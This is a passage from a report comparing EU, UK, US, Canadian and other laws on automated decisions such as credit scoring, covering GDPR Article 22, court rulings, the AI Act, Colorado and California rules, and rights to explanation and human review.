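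Sometimes the explanation is useful only to an expert. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model predicts will suffer from chronic fatigue, because vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Telling him that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan helps only if he knows that the prediction is based on the link between veganism and low iron, and that his disorder tends to have the opposite effect.

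Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who understands both the model and the law. The limit is necessary because repeated questions can reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model. This would give applicants more control over what they learn, but case workers are expensive, and Huang and Grote haven't tested the idea on real applicants. They also assume that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer made the final decision, a change that would have improved the score might not have changed her mind.

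For mistakes in the record, they recommend the much simpler step of asking applicants to confirm that their data are correct. The woman with 6,000 of debt could then correct the figure, and the lender could run her application again.

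## Law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Since the 1990s, EU law has restricted important decisions about people that computers make without human involvement, though its exceptions cover many loans. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU, but in February 2026 replaced it with one that permits most such decisions, as long as people can challenge them afterwards.

### From French courts to the GDPR

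*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a French data protection law of 6 January 1978. That law barred officials and private firms from judging someone's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile, and barred courts from basing a decision on such a profile even in part. France still has a separate, stricter rule for courts. It would seem to stop a French judge from giving a COMPAS score as a reason for a prison sentence, even alongside other reasons.

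An EU directive of October 1995 extended the idea to all member states, giving people the right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated evaluations of matters such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. A firm could still make automated decisions about a contract if it granted the person's request or had suitable safeguards, such as letting her give her point of view. A bank could therefore approve loans automatically without safeguards, but needed them for automatic refusals. This distinction was sensible because refused applicants have more need of a review.

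The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) dropped that distinction when it replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 keeps the right and adds explicit references to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as in credit scores and dropout warnings.

The GDPR doesn't apply to police and criminal courts when they handle data to deal with crime. A separate directive from 2016 bars them from making solely automated decisions that seriously harm someone, unless a law authorises this and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. Neither EU rule prevents a judge from considering a risk score, so countries without a rule like France's have more room to use these scores.

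### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant" one. Losing a social benefit is a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

In 2017, a working party of EU data protection authorities issued guidelines on which other effects are significant enough to trigger the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions. An effect can be significant because it changes someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes them from something. University admission decisions can qualify, as can prices high enough to shut someone out. The restrictions may therefore apply to a bank that offers riskier borrowers a loan at several times the usual charge,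 even if it doesn't refuse them. They probably don't apply to a dropout warning that leads only to a chat with a counsellor.

The word "solely" is the hardest to interpret. According to the guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person gives it only a token check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

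The GDPR still applied in the UK in 2020, when Ofqual used a formula to set A-level grades. Ofqual maintained that its method involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. Teachers ranked their pupils, but they couldn't change a grade they thought the formula had got wrong. The government withdrew the grades before any court decided whether the teachers' role meant that the decisions weren't automated.

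Even when all three conditions are met, an institution may decide automatically on any of three grounds:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person explicitly consents.

A bank will usually want to rely on the first ground. The working party read "necessary" narrowly, so a firm can't use this ground if there is an effective and less intrusive way to decide. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might have no practical alternative to sifting them automatically. Consent is a weak ground for a bank because it must be freely given, and an applicant who can't get the loan any other way has little choice.

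A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. To use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the firm also needs explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest. The preamble says these decisions should not concern children, which matters for schools, but the working party did not treat this as an absolute ban.

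### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender in Germany turned down a woman's loan application after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details and weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22.

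On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had reported that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also confirmed the working party's view that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody has objected. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on scoring authorised SCHUFA's practice, but expressed serious doubts about that law.

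A credit bureau therefore no longer falls outside Article 22 just because the bank employs a loan officer who nearly always follows the score. But the Court didn't define "strongly". Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a poor score, while another checks their income and savings and refuses 60%. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, but whether the second does is arguable. The same score may therefore count as a decision by the bureau when it goes to the first bank but not when it goes to the second, even though the bureau may not know how either bank uses it.

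### The right to an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency withheld details of the assessment as a trade secret.

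The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that an agency might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation described earlier, and it has the same weakness if the agency can choose which change to mention.

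The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on disclosure in such cases. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

In 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros for failing to adequately explain its automated rejections of credit card applications. The rejected applicants had good credit and had asked for the reasons.

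### Uber's fine

A much larger fine followed on 17 August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority ordered Uber to pay 825 million euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing them. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, it is the second-largest GDPR fine yet, after Meta's 1.2 billion euros. The case concerns events between 2018 and 2022 and began with a complaint in France. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

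Uber had temporarily suspended drivers when its software flagged them for possible fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The authority also found that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers lost their income from one moment to the next.

Uber rejects the decision and says it will appeal. It says that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it has never automated permanent deactivation, and that drivers can dispute a suspension. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, for example, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

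Uber's records should help settle whether a person reviewed the permanent deactivations, but a court will still have to judge whether any review was meaningful. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human involvement in dismissing several drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. For the brief suspensions, the question is instead whether losing a few days' work is a "similarly significant" effect, which it could well be for someone who relies on driving to pay the rent.

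The figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason, and it excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it isn't the total number of people the case concerns. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, and courts often reduce large fines on appeal. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for them.

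### The AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't protect a person when an official has genuinely considered their case, even if a bad score informed the decision. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers many of these decisions because it regulates the scoring system, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

The act's list of high-risk uses of AI includes assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on admission to schools and universities, and evaluating what students have learnt. It also includes helping courts apply the law to the facts of a case, and helping police and similar authorities assess the risk that someone will reoffend. The list would cover a system like GRADE, which the University of Texas used to select PhD students. A dropout warning like Wisconsin's doesn't clearly fall into any of the education categories, which is reasonable if schools use it only to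 offer help.

The definition of AI is also somewhat unclear. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude certain uses of traditional methods such as logistic regression. Lenders may argue that this exclusion covers simple points-based credit scores, although the act lists credit scoring as high-risk.

Four articles matter most to the people affected:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
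|---|---|---|
| 14 | The developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it |
| 26 | The institution that uses it | Have competent, trained people with real authority oversee it, monitor how it works, and tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and lenders that score individuals | Before first using it, assess whom it could harm and how, and plan for oversight and complaints |
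| 86 | The institution that uses it | On request, explain the system's role in a decision with serious effects, and the main elements of that decision |

Article 86 helps people whom Article 22 leaves out, because it applies to decisions based on a system's output even if a person made them. A refused borrower could ask how the score affected the loan officer's decision. She might not get a reliable answer, since loan officers, like judges, may not know how much a score has influenced them.

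Articles 14 and 26 rely on human overseers, who often fail to notice a system's mistakes. The articles do require overseers to have training and authority, which many older policies don't mention. Green would also require an institution to show by experiment that its staff make better decisions with the system than without it, but the articles don't.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), member states confirmed a compromise with the European Parliament on 13 May 2026 that postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. The EU adopted the change on 29 June. Systems already on the market by the new date are generally exempt until their developers change the design significantly, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A bank could therefore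 keep using an old model for years without being subject to most of these duties.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned anyone, including courts, from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children and type of car as examples of facts that shouldn't be enough to make someone a suspect. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

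A tool that flagged a man as a future burglar only because of his age, address and debts would be illegal. The Public Safety Assessment mostly counts convictions, pending charges and missed hearings, so a similar tool would probably be lawful in Europe, though high-risk. COMPAS is harder to classify because it combines criminal records with questions about attitudes, education and employment. The word "solely" is also a problem here, since adding one old conviction to a long list of personal characteristics might exempt a tool from the ban.

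### Human intervention for borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a stronger right. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages. A lender must use information on the borrower's income, expenses and other finances to assess whether she can repay. It may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records.

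If the assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for human intervention. This means that she can:

- get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision,
- put her own point of view to the lender, and
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses an applicant must tell her so without delay, and must also tell her whether it used automated processing and how to contest the result. Under Article 22, the bank could reply that a loan officer had made the decision. That reply fails under the directive if a computer helped to assess her, because the directive's test is whether the assessment "involves" automated processing.

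The directive also addresses the main danger of automatic approval by allowing a bank to lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. But it doesn't specify how thorough a review must be, so a bank could comply by having someone reread the same file for two minutes.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by November 2025. France adopted an ordinance in September 2025 that applies from the common date. In a country that is late, a borrower generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank and may have to rely on Article 22 in the meantime.

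### The plan to change Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed on the same three grounds. It would also let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

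Business groups want the change. A paper from the Czech confederation of industry (SP ČR, 2026) argues that legal ambiguity discourages innovation and that the new wording would fit better with the AI Act. *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the change would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit.

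The change in wording may matter less than EDRi fears, because a rule that allows something only on three grounds still forbids it on all others. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read a list of permissions more broadly. The change to what counts as "necessary" would have a clearer effect. At present, a bank that could afford to have a person review each application may struggle to show that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, having a loan officer available would no longer weaken the bank's case.

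Data protection authorities were milder than EDRi about the change to Article 22. According to *Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 press release from the EDPB, which brings national regulators together, they listed it among the changes that "need fine-tuning" and asked for clarification to make it meaningful and legally sound. They strongly opposed a new definition of personal data.

Member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, moved back towards the existing rule. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to remove the change to Article 22's structure. A further draft in May restated the right not to be subject to automated decisions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

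But the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of 22 June, keeps the looser test. The draft restores the familiar wording of the right, but its preamble explains that a firm may decide automatically under a contract even if a human could make the decision, which is the change that would help lenders most. If several automated methods would work equally well, the firm should choose the least intrusive.

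The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) lists a new approach to automated decisions among the position's main points.

Parliament had not adopted a position by late October. According to the privacy group noyb, cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), most centre-right members have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has pushed to keep the present ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. The Council, Parliament and Commission must agree on a text before anything changes, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

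### The UK's new rule

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether there was any, an institution must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. If an official merely confirms a score, the decision should still count as solely automated. Article 22B keeps strict limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other data, an institution no longer needs to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent. It needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, which for a bank can be its legitimate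 interest in assessing risk.

Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the institution must give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could require a proper review or declare a quick check sufficient.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, said in AI guidance written before the change that reviewers should take an active part and not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should weigh it against the available data and other relevant factors, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. The EU working party's view is similar, so the two regimes differ more in their rules for decisions made without human involvement than in what they count as involvement.

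The British approach is defensible because it lets a bank approve small loans automatically without arguing about whether automation is "necessary", while people who are refused keep the right to a human review. Its weakness is that it relies on people to complain. The EU's rule has the same weakness when one of its exceptions applies, which will often be the case for loans.

UK courts also don't have to follow rulings that the EU's Court of Justice has made since the end of 2020, including SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, although they may take them into account. A British credit bureau could therefore still argue that it only supplies scores and that lenders make the decisions.

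### One refused loan under both regimes

The applicant from the last section, whose file shows debts of 9,000 instead of 6,000, applies online for a loan of 5,700 on 1 December 2026. With the wrong figure, the bank's software estimates her risk of default at 8%, and it would have estimated 4% with the right one. The cut-off is 5%, so the software refuses her within seconds. In this comparison, the EU country has put the Consumer Credit Directive into national law:

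| | EU country | UK |
|---|---|---|
| May the bank refuse automatically? | Yes, if one of the three grounds in Article 22 applies | Yes, with an ordinary legal basis, if it used no sensitive data |
| What must it tell her at once? | That it refused her, that it used automated processing, and how to contest the result | That it refused her, and which credit reference agency's information led to the refusal, along with information about the automated decision |
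| Does the credit bureau also make a decision? | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on its score | Unsettled |
| Can she get a human review? | Yes | Yes |
| Can she get one if a loan officer properly considered her application with the help of the score? | Yes, under the directive | Not under Articles 22A to 22D |

In both the EU and the UK, she can ask to see her data and have the debt corrected. If she does, the bank can run her application again and approve the loan, and the differences between the two laws hardly matter. But she has to know that her file may be wrong. The explanation she gets in the EU is more likely to help her find the mistake, because the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a credit agency to explain how it actually used her data.

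Suppose instead that a loan officer had read the file, telephoned her about her income, and then refused her because of the debts. That is meaningful human involvement, so neither Article 22 nor its British replacement applies. In the EU, she could still demand an explanation and a review, because a computer helped to assess her. In the UK, she would have to rely on her general right to correct her data and on the bank's complaints procedure. The AI Act's high-risk duties can apply from 2 December 2027. If they covered the bank's system, the EU bank would also have to tell her that it had used the system in its decision.

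If her file had been correct and she was one of the people with an 8% risk who would have repaid, neither EU nor UK law would guarantee her the loan. The bank could review her case, apply the same cut-off and refuse her again.

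## Law in the United States, Canada and elsewhere

Americans have no general right to have a person make an important decision about them. Their rights depend on who is deciding and what the decision concerns. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and a few states regulate automated decisions more broadly. Courts also set their own limits on risk scores, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in the Loomis case.

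The constitutional guarantee of due process comes closest to a general rule, but it binds only governments, so a private bank doesn't owe its applicants a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is owed depends on how much that person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, how much extra safeguards would help, and what they would cost. This test resembles the earlier formula for the value of a review. The Court ruled that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing first, as long as he could have one afterwards.

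### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. The act and its rules, known as Regulation B, normally require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If the lender refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed its internal standards or that her score was too low isn't specific enough. These requirements apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

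A scoring model may use dozens of facts, so the lender has to work out which ones were the main reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These are invented figures for the woman whose file shows debts of 9,000 instead of 6,000:

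| Fact | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Gap | Average for all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 40 | 55 | 15 | 75 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Recent enquiries | 20 | 45 | 25 | 45 | 25 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects enquiries and her short history. The second selects debts and enquiries, which might prompt her to check the debts and find the mistake. Both answers are lawful and accurately reflect the model. A third reason would have helped her a great deal here, although according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help an applicant.

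She can also look for the error in her credit report. If the lender based its refusal on one, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the credit bureau, and she can get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents. Neither act entitles her to have a loan officer reconsider her application.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said that lenders couldn't avoid giving reasons by using a model too complex to explain. The duty to give reasons is in the statute, so it doesn't depend on that guidance. In November 2025, the Bureau proposed removing "disparate impact" from Regulation B, the principle that a lending rule can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others without a good enough justification, even if nobody intended it to. The proposal would not change the duty to give reasons. But an applicant who suspects that,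 say, her postcode is acting as a proxy for race would find those reasons less useful if she had to prove that the lender meant to discriminate.

### Colorado: which decisions count

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Charging someone much more than similar people can also count as a covered decision if the price is likely to deny that person access.

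Bail and sentencing are not on the list. The act also excludes routine matters such as scheduling, and student support that doesn't materially influence a covered decision. So a dropout warning that leads only to a talk with a counsellor would probably fall outside the act.

According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law said in October that the act doesn't apply to state and local governments, although it encouraged them to comply voluntarily. This reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which lists public benefits and mentions school districts' appeal procedures. If the department is right, the act protects people from private lenders but not from a state benefits office, which they can't avoid the way they can often avoid a lender.

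Colorado's act imposes duties on a covered decision only if the software "materially influences" it. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the act does not exempt decisions that a person makes.

Influence is hard to prove because people can agree with a score that didn't sway them. The department's October draft therefore presumed influence if the decision-maker's choice was consistent with the score and she had either seen it or been shown information that the software had screened using it. A firm could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that she had analysed substantial evidence of her own. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, but it makes sense to put the burden on the firm because only the firm has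 the records.

The department adopted final rules in November. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who mainly interviews the candidates that software ranked highest. The ranking may have materially influenced who got the job, even though the manager chose among the candidates she interviewed.

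### Colorado: what a refused applicant can do

Suppose that a lender in Denver refuses the woman with the wrong debts in February 2027. The act gives her rights at several stages, and the October draft set deadlines for most of them:

1. Before using the software, the lender must tell her that it will play a part. A prominent notice on the application page is enough.
2. Within 30 days of refusing her, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain her rights.
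3. If she asks, the lender must name the software and its developer, and list the types and sources of personal data it used. The draft allowed 15 days.
4. She can have incorrect data corrected. The draft allowed 45 days for a response.
5. She can ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, which the lender must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft allowed 10 days to acknowledge the request and 45 to finish.

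If she waits for each answer before taking the next step, and the lender uses all the time the draft allowed, she could wait 135 days for the result. She can save time by asking for the correction and the review together.

The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can have the 9,000 changed to 6,000, but she can't demand that the lender change her 8% risk of default to 4%. For the correction to affect the decision, the lender would have to run the application again or a reviewer would have to take the new figure into account.

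According to Mondaq, the October draft dropped a separate requirement to disclose the "principal reasons" for an adverse decision. Federal law still requires reasons for credit refusals, so the change would matter more to an applicant rejected by a private college, who could learn that software had ranked her without learning what had counted against her. A lender that sends a federal notice doesn't need to send a second one if the first contains everything Colorado requires.

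The act defines a reviewer as someone who is trained, has authority to change the decision, considers "relevant, available primary evidence", and doesn't default to the software's output. Reviewers must also have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. The October draft would also have protected them from retaliation and barred firms from using decision-making software to do the review. These conditions address several of the weaknesses described earlier, although firms don't have to test whether their reviewers correct more decisions than they make worse.

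### When a firm can decline a review

The phrase "commercially reasonable" could have let firms refuse any review that lost them money, even if the harm it would prevent to wrongly rejected applicants justified the expense.

The test in the October draft went beyond profit to include the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of the available evidence, the cost of a review, the firm's size and whether reviewers were available. No single factor was decisive. If the decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as food or shelter, a review was presumed reasonable unless the firm showed that the review was technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

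The last of these grounds is sensible when the law determines the result, but a firm could abuse it by assuming that its software is right. The draft's factors leave much to judgement, and a large bank would have more difficulty declining than a small lender with one loan officer would.

PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the adopted rules also specify when companies can decline a request for human review. The rules expressly treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, so the act can apply to a borrower long after she takes out a loan.

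### Who enforces Colorado's law

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights. An applicant whose request for a review goes unanswered can complain to him, but she can't sue under the act. She keeps her rights under other laws, such as those against discrimination. If the attorney general thinks a firm can fix a violation, he must normally give it 60 days to do so before taking action. This requirement doesn't apply to firms that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires on 1 January 2030.

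Legislators gave the Department of Law an extra $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act will be in force for only half of that year, but the sum is still very small for a law that covers most of the state's lenders, landlords and employers. Firms may therefore face little risk if they ignore an individual complaint.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" wouldn't bind him. It also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect.

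A lawsuit may give firms some of that time. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's original law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April, the court issued an order that both sides had agreed to. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the order bars the attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement over violations of either the old law or the new one that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request to block the law. The attorney general may therefore never be able to act against firms for violations during that period.

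xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make its request. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, says the department adopted them "late last week", so the deadline should fall in mid-December. It adds that xAI may not file at all. The rules themselves still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication before they could become final. The order doesn't strike down the act, so firms' duties still begin on 1 January unless a court or the legislature intervenes.

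### California

California's rules on automated decisions come from its consumer privacy law, and the main duties also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. The rules apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds: about 28 million dollars in annual revenue, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law has no such threshold and also applies to nonprofit organisations.

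These limits exclude many of the decisions discussed in this report. Public universities aren't businesses, and most private ones are nonprofits. California's privacy law also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules don't apply to many ordinary loan applications. The rules are more likely to help someone turned down by a large landlord's software.

The rules apply only if the software replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it. It does so when a business uses the output to decide without "human involvement", which requires a reviewer who meets three conditions. As Taft Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) sets them out, the reviewer must:

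- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A clerk who approves whatever the software recommends doesn't meet the conditions, but they don't specify how much time a reviewer must have. The definition was a compromise. Critics had objected that earlier drafts might cover spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people, according to the National Law Review, and Governor Gavin Newsom had urged the privacy regulator to be careful.

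In California, a landlord with a qualifying reviewer has none of these duties, even if the reviewer usually follows the score. In Colorado, the same landlord would still have to inform applicants and might have to reconsider their cases. California's law therefore gives firms a stronger reason to employ a competent reviewer, but it relies heavily on that reviewer to protect people. Colorado's approach seems safer because reviewers often fail to notice bad scores.

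If nobody qualifies as a reviewer, the landlord must tell applicants in advance about the software, their right to opt out and the process they would go through instead. Applicants can also ask how the software used their information and what it produced. A business can refuse to let people opt out if it offers them an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. There is also an exception for tools that only assess how well someone would perform at a job or on a course, provided they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

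An appeal may be more useful than opting out. An applicant has to opt out before she knows the result, so she could give up an automatic approval and get a slower or harsher decision from a person. With an appeal, only people who are refused need to do anything, although the review has the weaknesses described earlier. An opt-out is most useful to somebody who knows that her file will mislead the software, such as a tenant whose record still shows an old debt she has paid off.

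### The federal government against the states

The Department of Justice's involvement in the Colorado case is part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, ordering the department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so unless Congress overrides the law, the task force has to persuade judges that it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law.

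The Federal Trade Commission makes another argument in a draft policy statement: some state restrictions affecting the accuracy of AI outputs may conflict with Section 5 of its founding act, which forbids deceptive business practices, because a state might force a company to distort its system's outputs. The statement was still a proposal as of mid-October 2026. The argument seems to fit Colorado's new law poorly, since that law mainly requires notices, corrections and reviews, and doesn't require lenders to change an accurate score.

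In the United States, federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train the people who oversee them. They must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

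The memorandum's "principal basis" trigger is narrower than Colorado's. An official who weighs a score alongside an interview might say that the score was only one consideration, not the principal basis. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements. The memorandum doesn't cover courts, so it doesn't bind a federal judge who sees a risk score.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, also applies to federal departments and not to banks or criminal courts. It covers systems that support an official as well as those that decide alone. A department fills in a questionnaire about the system, and the score determines its level:

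| Level | Likely effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Departments must also do more to explain and test systems at the higher levels, and must tell people how to challenge a decision. The directive gives officials a clear way to apply the intuition that people should make important decisions, because it lets a system decide alone only at Levels I and II.

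The point at which a person must make the final decision can shift for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Level III starts just above half of the questionnaire's maximum impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking its data, the system's impact score falls by 15%. A system that scored 55% would then fall below half and become Level II, so the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. This is reasonable if the precautions prevent mistakes, but a mistake that does occur is just as hard for the person affected to reverse.

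The directive also assumes that a human decision is safer when the stakes are high, which is true only if the person corrects more harm than she causes.

### Other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes certain uses of AI as "high-impact", including loan screening and the evaluation of school pupils. Firms must tell people in advance that they use such a system, have humans supervise it, and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible. A separate privacy law lets people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights. They can't refuse if the decision is based on consent, a contract or another law, as many loan decisions will be, but they can still ask for an explanation.

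From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty covers decisions that a program makes by itself and those where it does something substantially and directly related to the decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by having an official sign the result. Researchers and journalists could use these policies to find out where automated decisions happen. A refused loan applicant would learn from the policy that the lender uses software, but not why it refused her, and the duty doesn't entitle her to a review.

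Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, but it does not require a human reviewer. The original text did, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt by Congress to keep that requirement. A lender might therefore be able to answer a complaint by running another program. This could help if the second program used corrected data or a different model, but running the same model on the same file would repeat the result.

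Brazil has much stricter rules for its courts. In 2025, the National Council of Justice, which oversees them, barred judges from basing rulings on AI that evaluates people's traits or behaviour to predict whether they will offend again. A Brazilian judge would therefore have trouble using COMPAS, even with the five warnings that Wisconsin requires.

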